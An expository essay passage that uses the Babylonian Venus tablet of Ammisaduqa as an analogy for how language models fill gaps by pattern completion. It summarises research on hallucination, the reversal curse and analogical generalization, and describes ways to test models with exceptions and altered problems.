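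The gaps in omens 1 to 9, by contrast, cover almost the whole range that Huber calculated. Only omen 3's 20-day gap falls outside it, by one day. The gaps also vary with the seasons as they should, at least at the extremes. The 20-day gap comes in late summer, and one of the two 3-day gaps comes in winter. Someone inventing irregular numbers would be unlikely to get this right without knowing how Venus behaves.

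Even here, not every number is an observation. Somebody calculated the gaps from the dates, and the predictions were added separately. The same prediction of a good harvest follows omens 2, 6, 12 and 15. The gap in omen 9 is also suspicious. It falls in summer, when Venus should be invisible for about two weeks, but the tablet gives 7 days, the scheme's value. The corresponding omen from eight years later, when the gap should be nearly the same, gives 15 days. Huber thinks ancient scribes used the scheme to repair broken passages of the tablet, and omen 9 may be one of these repairs. If so, it resembles the earlier example of a model that takes a drug's name from a patient's record but fills in the usual dose.

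### A good total from wrong parts

The scheme's four periods add up to 19 months and 17 days, or 587 days if each month has 30 days. This is only 3 days more than the true cycle of 584 days, but the individual periods are much less accurate. In the next table, the realistic figures for the gaps are the middles of Huber's ranges, and the figure for each of the two periods of visibility is half of the remaining days in the true cycle.

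| Part of the cycle | Scheme (days) | Realistic figure (days) | Error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the east | 245 | 256 | −11 |
| Invisible behind the sun | 90 | 62 | +28 |
| Visible in the west | 245 | 256 | −11 |
| Invisible in front of the sun | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| **Total** | **587** | **584** | **+3** |

The long gap is about four weeks too long, and the other three periods together are too short by nearly the same amount. Real lunar months average 29.53 days, which would reduce the scheme's total to about 578 days, still within about 1% of the true figure.

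A scribe who used the scheme to predict an event one full cycle ahead would therefore have been off by less than a week, but his prediction of when Venus would return from behind the sun would have been three to five weeks late. Checking only the total would not have revealed this error. The same can happen when a language model forecasts a year's sales month by month, so an accurate annual total is weak evidence that the monthly figures are right.

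The scheme was still an achievement. Pingree called it crude, but also the earliest surviving mathematical theory of any planet. Its author had to recognise that Venus's movements repeat, so Pingree thought the scheme must be later than the observations. It gives an approximate answer for any month, while a list of old sightings covers only the months in which somebody happened to see Venus appear. The scheme is misleading only if a reader takes its dates for records of sightings.

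### Irregular entries that are also wrong

Irregularity is not enough to show that omens 1 to 9 are reliable. Omens 11 to 21 are also irregular, with no constant gap and no constant step, yet Pingree judged six of the eleven (11, 14, 16, 17, 19 and 20) impossible as they stand.

In omen 11, Venus disappears in the west on the eleventh day of month III and returns on the fifteenth day of month XII, after a stated gap of 9 months and 4 days. Venus never stays invisible for anywhere near that long. Pingree found that the disappearance belongs in month XII, which makes the gap 4 days. The stated gap exactly matches the interval from the wrong date to the return, so although it looks like a precise measurement, somebody probably calculated it after the copying error had entered the text.

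In omen 17, Venus disappears in the east and stays away for 1 month and 16 days, which falls between the short gap and the long one and fits neither. A scribe who repeated it as omen 60 corrected the direction to west but still gave a gap of more than a month.

Repetition doesn't make these numbers more reliable. Omens 38 to 59 repeat most of the earlier ones, arranged by month. The gap in omen 14 is 5 months and 16 days, and in its repetition it is 5 months and 17 or 18 days, depending on the copy. All of these lengths are impossible. The two lists nearly agree because they come from the same source, which already contained the error. A false statement on many web pages can likewise go back to one mistake, in which case a model trained on all of them has only one piece of evidence.

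The regularity of omens 22 to 33 is therefore good evidence that a rule generated them. Omens 11 to 21 are irregular, but that is only weak evidence of a sound record, because copying errors are irregular too. Omens 1 to 9 deserve more trust because most of them fit Venus's actual behaviour.

### A report among the omens

Omen 10 is the shortest entry. It records that Venus disappeared in the east on the twenty-fifth day of month XII, and then gives a year name, the Year of the Golden Throne. It has no gap, no return and no prediction.

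Babylonians named each year after an event, and this name belongs to the eighth year of Ammisaduqa. The Jesuit scholar Franz Xaver Kugler made the connection in 1912, which is why the tablet bears the king's name. Reiner thinks omen 10 began as a report of an observation, and argues that it was never a complete omen that a scribe shortened to fit in the year name. Diviners of the same period wrote dated reports of what they found in sheep entrails, and fourteen of the sixteen known in 1975 came from Ammisaduqa's reign.

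A single year name is weak evidence for dating a whole text, especially since other kings also named years after golden thrones. Huber's *Dating by Month-Lengths Revisited* finds much stronger support in the calendar. Twelve lunar months are about eleven days shorter than a solar year, so the Babylonians sometimes added a thirteenth. They did this by repeating either month VI or month XII, but they followed no fixed cycle in this period, so nobody could work out the extra months of a particular reign from a rule.

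The Venus dates imply when the Babylonians added extra months to their calendar. From the return of Venus in month XI of year 1 to its return in month XII of year 17, the calendar advances by 16 years and 1 month, or 193 ordinary months. Venus completed ten cycles in that time, which take about 198 months, so the calendar must have had five extra months. The dates of the other omens narrow down when each was added. Business contracts from Ammisaduqa's reign, which have nothing to do with omens, show when the Babylonians actually added them.

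| Extra month implied by the Venus dates | Extra month in the contracts |
|---|---|
| Year 4, second VI or second XII | Year 4, second XII |
| Year 5, second VI | Year 5, second VI |
| Year 9, second XII, or year 10, second VI | Year 10, second VI |
| Year 11, second VI | Year 11, second VI |
| Year 13, second VI or second XII, or year 14, second VI | Year 13, second XII |

There are 30,030 ways to place three second VIs and two second XIIs in years 2 to 16. Huber estimated that at least 6,000 of these would have kept the calendar reasonably in step with the seasons. Only four fit the Venus dates, so the chance of a match by luck is about 4 in 6,000, or less than one in a thousand. This figure is rough because the calculation treats all the reasonable patterns as equally likely.

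One of these matches, in year 5, involves an extra month that in 1975 rested on unpublished contracts nobody had confirmed. A contract now at Cornell University has since confirmed the extra month.

This is the best evidence that much of the tablet goes back to observations from Ammisaduqa's reign. It also weakens Pingree's 1975 suggestion that some or all of omens 12 to 20 might have nothing to do with that king. But it doesn't correct the corrupt dates or show when Ammisaduqa lived.

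### The danger of circular dating

To find out when Ammisaduqa lived, scholars calculate the movements of Venus for different centuries and look for a match with the tablet. Five cycles of Venus take 99 lunar months minus 4 days, or about eight years, so every eight years the planet repeats its behaviour at the same season but about 4 days earlier in the lunar month. After seven or eight of these periods, the shifts add up to about a month, and the dates fit again. This is why the main candidates for the first year of his reign, 1702, 1646, 1638 and 1582 BC, are mostly 56 or 64 years apart.

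Choosing between the candidate years is difficult when so many of the tablet's numbers are wrong. A scholar picks a year, calculates the dates for Venus and compares them with the tablet's. Where they disagree, he calls the tablet's date a scribal error and leaves it out or corrects it. The remaining dates then fit well, and he takes the fit as support for the year he picked.

Pingree called it "extremely risky" to use omens 11 to 21 in this way. The tablet is supposed to test the proposed year, but it can't if every mismatch is counted as a scribal error. He pointed to the mathematician B. L. van der Waerden, who preferred 1582 BC. Of the 22 dates in omens 11 to 21, van der Waerden rejected or altered nine and used numbers that no copy contains for two more.

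The results up to 1975 bear Pingree out. Working largely from the same readings of the tablet, J. K. Fotheringham put Ammisaduqa's first year in 1921 BC, David Sidersky in 1702, Arthur Ungnad in 1646 and Friedrich Cornelius in 1582. Some of these scholars also considered other historical evidence, but none of them found that the tablet ruled out his date.

Pingree proposed using only omens 1 to 10, and only to rule years out. He argued that these omens exclude most years but can't be used to choose between the rest. Leaving out the later omens changes little, because scholars already ignored them whenever they conflicted with the earlier ones.

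A test that rules years out can be very effective. At the middle of the short gap, Venus is too close to the sun to be seen, so the gap in a genuine record must include that moment. In 1998, Hermann Gasche and colleagues proposed 1550 BC. Huber found that for that year, 11 of the tablet's 13 short gaps miss the calculated midpoint, and the other two are in passages that there are other reasons to consider corrupt. Scribal error can't plausibly explain so many misses.

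### Huber's reply

Huber accepts that between 20% and 40% of the tablet's numbers contain gross errors, but points out that at least 60% are then sound. He also noticed that nobody before 1982 had shown that the best-fitting year did any better than the best of several wrong years would by luck.

He therefore used separate evidence to choose candidate years and to test them. He dropped the most doubtful Venus dates and used the same 38 of the 50 for every year he tried, so he could not discard different dates to suit different candidates. This left 20 possible first years between 1977 and 1363 BC. He then tested them against evidence from outside the tablet, the lengths of months in contracts, using the same method as for the kings of Ur. A wrong year should disagree with about 47% of the recorded 30-day months, while later Babylonian documents suggest about 33% for a correct year.

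Of the 20 candidates, 1702 BC fit best. If all 20 were wrong, the best of them would fit that well only about 5% of the time. With only four candidates, the figure falls to about 1%. The Venus dates also fit 1702 better than its main rivals. On average, they are about two days too early for 1646 and about two days too late for 1638.

This answers the charge of circularity in principle, because the month lengths could have contradicted every candidate. But the result has become less secure. By 2010, Huber had 27 month lengths from Ammisaduqa's reign, and 1702 BC disagreed with 8 of them. When five more became available, the number of disagreements rose to 12. A randomly chosen wrong year would fit at least that well about 18% of the time.

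Huber then added 17 month lengths from the reign of the previous king, Ammiditana. The result depends on whether the Babylonians added an extra month near the change of king, which no surviving document mentions them doing. The table shows how many of the 49 month lengths disagree with each candidate. A correct year should have about 16 disagreements and a wrong one about 23.

| Ammisaduqa's first year | Without the extra month | With the extra month |
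|---|---|---|
| 1702 BC | 23 | 15 |
| 1646 BC | 25 | 29 |
| 1638 BC | 24 | 28 |
| 1582 BC | 25 | 22 |

All four candidates look wrong unless we assume the extra month, which makes 1702 BC look right. An unrecorded month that rescues a favoured date resembles the scribal errors that Pingree complained about, but Huber makes the assumption openly and allows every candidate to benefit from it. If the four years start out equally likely and the extra month has a 10% chance of being real, the probability of 1702 BC is 91%. It drops to 46% if there was no extra month.

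### Where the dating stands

Most specialists now accept that the tablet contains real observations. De Jong, in *Die Venustafeln des Ammi-saduqa und ihre Bedeutung fur die astronomische Datierung*, a review of a book by Joachim Mebert, considers this clear to anyone who has studied the dates in detail, although he agrees that copying and editing may have damaged them. He puts the remaining uncertainty about the period at more than 150 years, with proposals ranging from 1702 to 1550 BC.

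Tree rings and radiocarbon from timbers at Kültepe and Acemhöyük in Anatolia now point to a date between these extremes. They support the Middle Chronology, which puts Ammisaduqa's first year in 1646 BC or, in its lower version, 1638 BC. These are the two candidates that fit Huber's Venus dates and month lengths badly, a conflict he calls "seemingly irreconcilable".

The Babylonians may have recorded Venus differently. Werner Nahm suggests that they wrote down the first date on which they could confirm that the planet had appeared or disappeared. Cloud would then have made all the dates late, which is the pattern needed for 1638 BC to be correct. Huber isn't persuaded. If observers noted the first and last nights on which they saw Venus, cloud would make the appearances late but the disappearances early, and the effects would roughly cancel out.

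The timbers don't yet settle the choice between 1646 and 1638 BC. Researchers convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates using a calibration curve built from wood of known age. Manning, Barjamovic and Lorentzen found that an older version of the curve has a small wiggle that is missing from a later, smoother version. Using the older curve moved their best fit eight years later, towards 1638. Manning, Wacker and colleagues (2020), in *Radiocarbon offsets and old world chronology as relevant to Mesopotamia, Egypt, Anatolia*, examined three series of measurements from the Mediterranean and Anatolia that differ, or may differ, from the newest curve. Such small differences matter because the two candidate dates are only eight years apart.

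## Why trained models fill gaps by analogy

Whoever wrote the regular Venus omens worked from a rule he could have explained to a colleague. A language model is given no such rule and learns from examples, like the students who picked up the principles of divination from finished omens. A handful of examples can be enough for it to fill gaps in its data. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) links this behaviour to the way training adjusts a model's parameters, and argues that a single process produces both correct inferences and invented ones.

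### An experiment with invented people

Huang and colleagues *fine-tuned* five language models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of new sentences. The sentences described invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and an "implication", such as speaking French. The training sentences gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20% of each group. For example, a model might learn that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The researchers then tested what it had inferred about Raul's language.

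The researchers repeated the experiment with five kinds of pairs. One kind matched cities with their real languages, and another shuffled them, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three paired unrelated things: countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music. A model that continues the pattern in these cases will infer that Raul codes in Java just because someone else from the same country does.

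For each person in the test, the model ranked all ten possible answers (the five facts and the five implications) by probability. The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern, where 0 is the top. A random ranking would average 4.5, and a ranking that put the five answers of the right type first, in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and language (real) | City and language (shuffled) | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
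|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With real pairs, every model ranked the right language first almost every time. But the models also picked up most of the arbitrary links. For made-up pairs, 17 of the 20 results are below 2. Gemma's 0.19 for programming languages means it put the pattern's answer first for at least 81% of the people.

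The arbitrary pairings were still harder to learn than the real ones. Qwen failed on two of the four arbitrary pairings, and several other results are only slightly better than 2. Huang and colleagues think the real pairings are easier because they match what the models learned in pre-training. The arbitrary ones contradict it, so a model has to override what it learned about Paris.

The models learned the link, whether it was real or invented, from only four people per group with a known implication. Most people know that a country doesn't determine which programming language its residents use, and the pre-training data probably contained enough evidence for the models to learn this too. Without that knowledge, a person might make the same guess after meeting four Java programmers from one country. Huang and colleagues call the result hallucination. Raul doesn't exist, so the model can't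 be wrong about which language he uses, but its answer is a clear case of spurious systematicity.

### How training completes the pattern

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues studied a much smaller model that behaves in the same way. It is a *transformer*, the design behind current language models, but with only one layer. Its knowledge sits in a matrix (a table of numbers) called *W*, with a row for each possible answer and a column for each person and each relation, such as "speaks". If the question is what Raul speaks, the model's score for "French" is the sum of two entries:

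score = *W*(French, Raul) + *W*(French, speaks).

The entry for "speaks" is about the same for every language, so it only raises the scores of languages over other words. Choosing the right language depends on the entries for Raul. But no training sentence mentions what Raul speaks, so none directly raises *W*(French, Raul) above his entries for other languages.

Whether it rises anyway depends on how the model stores *W*. An *unfactorised* model stores each entry as a separate number, while a *factorised* model stores two matrices, *O* and *V*, whose product is *W*. *O* has a list of numbers for every answer, and *V* has a list of the same length for every person and relation. To find an entry of *W*, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Transformers normally use the factorised form.

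Alice's list has to give a high score with both "Paris" and "French". The simplest way to do this is to make the lists for "Paris" and "French" similar. Raul's list has to give a high score with "Paris", so it now gives one with "French" as well. In the unfactorised model, *W*(French, Raul) is a separate number, so what the model learns about Alice doesn't affect it.

The two forms can represent exactly the same matrices if the lists are long enough, so the difference comes from training, not from what the models can store. Huang and colleagues trained both on 80 people in 20 groups of four, with the implication known for only one person per group. Both models learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised model also gave the pattern's answer for all the other people. Huang and colleagues prove that, from a uniform start, the unfactorised model can only spread its probability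 evenly over the 20 implications for those people, giving each implication 5% or less.

### A matrix with one gap

An "economical" solution here is a small weight matrix. Many different matrices would fit the training data. Training adjusts the parameters (weights) by gradient descent, which follows the direction that reduces the error fastest. Huang and colleagues show that as training continues, the proportions between the weights approach those of the smallest matrix that scores every correct training answer above the alternatives by at least a fixed amount. This smallness is a side effect of the algorithm that nobody asks for. What counts as small differs between the two models.

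For the unfactorised model, size means the *Frobenius norm*, ‖*W*‖<sub>F</sub>, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the factorised model, size means the *nuclear norm*, ‖*W*‖<sub>*</sub>, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly each independent pattern is present. If every row is a multiple of the same row, the matrix contains one pattern and has only one singular value above zero. For a given *W*, the nuclear norm also equals the lowest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries in *O* and *V*, which is why training the factors separately makes it small.

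A matrix with two answers and two people is enough to show the effect. A 1 marks a link in the training data, and *x* marks the gap.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* |

The squared entries add up to 3 + *x*², so

‖*W*‖<sub>F</sub> = √(3 + *x*²).

This is smallest when *x* = 0. The unfactorised model therefore leaves the gap empty.

A matrix of this size has two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. The square of their sum equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the size of the determinant. The determinant is 1 × *x* − 1 × 1 = *x* − 1, so

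‖*W*‖<sub>*</sub> = σ₁ + σ₂ = √(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|),

where the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The next table gives both norms for several values of *x*.

| *x* | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at *x* = 1, which completes the pattern. Both rows are then (1, 1), so the factorised model can build the whole matrix from one list for the answers and one for the people, both (1, 1). Half the sum of the squares is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2. Leaving the gap empty would require a second pattern to cancel the first one in that cell, which would raise this total to 2.24, so the model needs more weight to leave Raul unlinked to French than to link him to it.

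### How few examples are enough

Huang and colleagues also calculate how firmly the model completes the pattern. Let m_train be the number of people in each group whose implication appears in the training data, and m_test the number whose implication is missing. The *margin* is the score of the pattern's answer minus the score of a rival answer. If the weights are scaled so that the margin is at least 1 on every training question, then under certain regularity conditions the margin on the missing implications is at least

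min(1, √(m_train / m_test)),

that is, the smaller of 1 and the square root of the ratio. For one known person and three missing ones, as in the experiment with 80 people, it is √(1/3), or about 0.577. In the unfactorised model, the margin over other implications is exactly 0.

Adding two more people like Raul to the small matrix gives the same number. The rows become (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, *x*, *x*, *x*), and the nuclear norm is √(5 + 3*x*² + 2√3|*x* − 1|), which is smallest at *x* = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The model fills the three gaps, but less strongly than it stores the known case.

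The bound is above zero whenever there is at least one known person. With one known and 100 missing, it is 0.1, which is enough to put the pattern's answer first. Further training can also make the model much more confident about Raul's language without teaching it anything new about him. If all the scores grow tenfold, a margin of 0.577 becomes 5.77, and the model gives the pattern's answer about 320 times the probability of any single rival. If the scores grow twentyfold, the ratio is about 100,000.

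These proofs concern a one-layer linear model, while a real language model has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them. In the proof for the factorised model, Huang and colleagues also hold fixed the attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the answer. The proof describes where training leads if it continues indefinitely, but real training stops. It also treats each person as a single new symbol, although a real model has already seen many names in other contexts. The theory predicts that models will learn true and arbitrary links in the same way, and the results of the fine-tuning experiments are broadly consistent with this, but the theory doesn't explain why Qwen learned some arbitrary links and missed others.

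*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a competing explanation, based on other cases in which fine-tuned models act on conclusions that no training sentence states. In many of these cases, a common fine-tuning method had essentially added the same fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity on every input, which steered the model towards a general concept. This explanation fits less easily with the experiment on invented people, in which five groups need five different answers. The two explanations may each be right for different tasks.

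### False attributions that vanish during learning

Older work had already made it clear that multiplying two matrices matters. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) wanted to explain why children sometimes hold false beliefs they can't have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. They analysed a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its output comes from the product of two weight matrices, as in the factorised model.

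This network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. It first learns what living things have in common, then separates animals from plants, and only later separates birds from fish. The time it takes to learn a distinction is roughly

*t* = (τ / *s*) × ln(*s* / ε),

where *s* is the strength of the distinction in the data, τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate, ε is the tiny value at which the weights start, and ln is the natural logarithm. A distinction that is twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

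Suppose each stage finishes before the next begins, and 1 means "can fly". One of the four living things can fly, so the network's first prediction for the salmon is 0.25. Once the network separates animals from plants, the prediction rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. When it separates birds from fish, the prediction falls to 0. The prediction for the salmon gets worse for a while because separating animals from plants first is the fastest way to reduce the network's error over all the items.

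Saxe and colleagues prove that a shallow network, with a single weight matrix, never makes this kind of mistake. It learns all the distinctions at about the same time, and every prediction moves steadily towards its correct value. The two networks can compute the same functions, as can the two models of Huang and colleagues.

Training removes the error about the salmon because the training data include the fact that it can't fly. But the data contain nothing about Raul's programming language, so no amount of training on them will correct that answer.

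### Rules applied to known exceptions

Even when the training data contain a correction, a model may ignore it. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports an experiment with an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. In this language, "remove_first A, B C" drops the A and leaves B C. "Echo" repeats the last letter, so "echo remove_first A, B C" would normally give B C C. But the researchers changed the training data so that "echo" and "remove_first" had a different meaning whenever they occurred together, which made A B C the correct answer. They did the same for three other pairs of instructions. The training data never included the regular answers for these pairs, so a model could produce one only by combining the instructions' usual meanings.

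The networks often gave the regular answer to exceptions, which were about a thousandth as frequent in training as the rarer instruction in each pair. When this error was most common during training, a transformer made it on 88% of the exceptions, a convolutional network on 79%, and an LSTM on 68%.

What happened later depended on how common the exceptions were. At five times the original frequency, the networks hardly applied the rule to them. At a tenth of the original frequency, the transformer and the LSTM still gave the regular answer even after training had settled, and only the convolutional network memorised some of the exceptions. The LSTM also went through an intermediate stage in which its answers matched neither the rule nor the exception.

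The experiment used small networks on an artificial task, and the researchers warn against drawing general conclusions about the three designs. Still, it shows that the right answer for a case can be in a model's training data and have no effect on the model's output. This is especially likely for a rare fact that conflicts with a common pattern.

### Rules or analogies

A model can complete a pattern by applying a rule or by comparing the new case with similar ones it has memorized, and the two methods give the same answer when the pattern is perfectly regular. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a pattern with many irregularities, the English nouns formed by adding *-ity* or *-ness* to an adjective. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* ("availability") and those in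 *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfishness"), but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* take either.

They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. They invented 200 adjectives that don't occur in that text, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded which ending GPT-J gave the higher probability. They then fitted two simpler programs to the same text. One extracts rules, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every word, adds up how similar the new word is to the examples of each ending, and chooses the ending with the highest total. The table shows how often each program agreed with GPT-J, using the better of two versions of each.

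| Adjective ending | Rule program | Analogy program |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The programs differ on the invented word "pepulative". The rule program chooses "pepulativity", because most similar adjectives take *-ity*. But for one very similar adjective, "manipulative", the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The analogy program that counts every occurrence chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

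The analogy program's advantage is small, and for *-ive* it could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it should be equally confident in the right ending for common and rare words. Instead, it was more confident about common words in every class, even the most regular ones. They conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for these nouns. This goes a little too far, since a model could memorise common words and still apply a rule to new ones. But the gap in confidence between common and rare words was larger in classes with more irregular neighbours, which fits the analogy account well.

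This kind of analogy differs from how people form words. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers about the invented adjectives, and an analogy program that counts each known word once, however common it is, matched their choices best. GPT-J matched the majority's choice 63% of the time on *-ive* words and 50% on *-ous* words, while GPT-4, a larger and newer model, matched it only 44% and 40% of the time. Neither model is current, so newer ones may behave differently.

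If models work this way, their errors will be less regular than the constant steps of the Venus scheme. A model's answer may depend on which similar case appeared most often in its training text, so the series it generates can have irregularities that look like signs of real data.

### Symmetries that models leave incomplete

Models don't complete every pattern, even when it is simple and reliable. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind and then asked about them in both directions. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences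 gave the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders in the training data so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible, but it made no difference. They found a similar gap for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

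The failure occurs with facts stored in a model's parameters. If a prompt contains "A is B", the model can easily work out that B is A. A model might therefore miss a conclusion when the fact comes from its training, but draw it when a retrieved document supplies the same fact.

The usual explanation is that training is one-directional. A model that predicts each word from the words before it practises producing B after A, but not A after B (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Early comparisons supported this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved results by also training a model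 on text with the word order reversed but names left intact.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a gap that a model failed to fill. One of the paper's datasets is a grid of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, with every fact stated in both directions, which makes 40,000 statements. The researchers removed the reverse of 200 facts and trained a small model on the other 39,800 statements. The model got nearly all of the 200 wrong. Training it to predict hidden words raised accuracy to almost 100%, but accuracy fell back to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asks for. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

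So why does a model infer that Raul codes in Java, which has no basis, but fail to reverse a fact, which is always valid? Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, answer with the same mathematics. Suppose a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob. If we leave out the words for the relations, the matrix looks like this:

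| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | no data | *x* |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | no data |

In Raul's matrix, three of the four cells had data, and fitting them with the smallest nuclear norm also filled the fourth. Here only one cell has data. With zeros in the two other cells, the nuclear norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest at *x* = 0, so even a factorised model leaves the missing cell at zero. Facts about other couples don't help in this simplified case, because they involve neither Alice nor Bob.

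The theory suggests that the model should reverse the fact if it also learns that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob. The two cells marked "no data" then become 1, so the matrix again has three known cells and one gap, and the nuclear norm is smallest at *x* = 1. This remedy is strange because the added statements contain no information about who is married to whom.

Ma and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 100 invented couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. The result also depended on *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights during training and so lowers the nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. This suggests that small weights matter in a real language model too, although shrinking them too much reduces accuracy.

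The experimental results only partly match the theory. Plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect on reversal, and the method worked only with sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were short numbers but about 10% for longer names. The model also learned a false pattern before the true one. After a few training steps, it answered nearly every question about Bob's wife with "Bob", because the answer in the training sentences was often the name that came after "the wife of". So even harmless, true sentences can teach a model a pattern that leads it to a false answer.

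### Why one mechanism gives both kinds of answer

The numbers in Raul's matrix don't depend on what the labels mean. If the second row is "Java" instead of "French", the same value fills the gap. That value is useful for "French" but not for "Java", because where someone lives usually affects which language they speak. The three sentences in the training data don't contain that fact, so a model can use it only if it has learned it elsewhere. This may be why the real pairs did better than the made-up ones.

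For the same reason, it is hard to remove the false inferences and keep the good ones. The unfactorised model never makes the false inference that Raul codes in Java or the good one that he speaks French. Adding more residents who code in Java would only strengthen the link. A resident who uses another programming language, or data about Raul himself, could weaken it, but the experiments with exceptions suggest that a single mention may not be enough.

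The risk is greatest for a poorly documented case that shares some features with well-documented ones. Damson is such a case in the ferry timetable, where a model would have three examples of the link between winter and summer ferries and one gap to fill. Whether researchers can recognise a filled gap from the model's internal activity is a separate question. Without looking inside the model, the most direct test is to ask it about cases where the pattern is known to fail.

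## Testing a model with exceptions, impossible cases and altered problems

Someone who sees only a model's answers can still test whether they come from a scheme, by asking about cases where the scheme and the facts disagree. In the ferry timetable, a question about Birch is useless for this, because a model with data and a model with only the twenty-minute interval would both say 6:20. Damson is a good question only if its ferry breaks the pattern. The procedure has four steps:

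1. Ask about many ordinary cases and look for what repeats, such as a constant interval or a fixed pairing.
2. Describe the suspected scheme precisely enough to predict the model's next answer.
3. Find cases where the scheme gives a wrong answer and another source gives the right one.
4. Ask about these cases and some ordinary ones in the same words, several times each, in a new conversation every time.

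The ordinary cases are a control, because a model that also gets those wrong has some other problem. Four kinds of query suit the third step.

| Query | Ferry example | If the model follows the scheme | If the model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known exception | The notice at Damson says 7:30. | It says 7:00, so the pattern outweighed any data it had. | It has data on this exception, but its other answers may still be extrapolated. |
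| A case that cannot exist | Nobody has ever built a harbour called Elder. | It gives a time, which can't rest on data about Elder. | It can recognise a missing case, at least this one. |
| A familiar problem with one decisive change | In this timetable, summer ferries leave an hour later than winter ones. | It subtracts the hour as usual, so it ignored the change. | It used the changed detail. |
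| A new rule absent from any training text | The minutes past seven equal the number of letters in the harbour's name. | It says 7:00 for Damson, so the old pattern outweighed the rule. | It says 7:06, which it must have worked out. |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the answer is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a model that follows the scheme would give 7:00 for Damson 90% of the time, and a model with data from the notice would give it only 5% of the time. An answer of 7:00 then multiplies the odds that the model follows the scheme by 18. For Birch, both models would give the same answer, so the odds don't change.

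### Known exceptions

The experiment with "echo" and "remove_first" showed that a model can apply a rule to an exception even when its training data contain the right answer. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) looked for similar behaviour in AlphaFold 3, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

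Most proteins keep their overall shape, or fold, when a little of their sequence changes, but certain changes make fold-switching proteins adopt a different fold. The researchers took 15 of these proteins and altered the parts that experiments had linked to the switch. They scored the similarity between predicted shapes from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more means the same fold. Until about 40% of the sequence had changed, AlphaFold 3 mostly predicted the old fold, and its new predictions scored 0.63 on average against its prediction for the unaltered protein.

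AlphaFold 3's predictions were just as rigid in a larger test on 200 proteins, in which the researchers chose the most disruptive changes they could. With 40% of the sequence changed, single-chain proteins still kept their predicted fold on average. Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures, but its predictions were equally rigid for proteins with no similar protein in the training data. That looks more like a general rule that changes to the sequence matter little than like recall of a particular protein.

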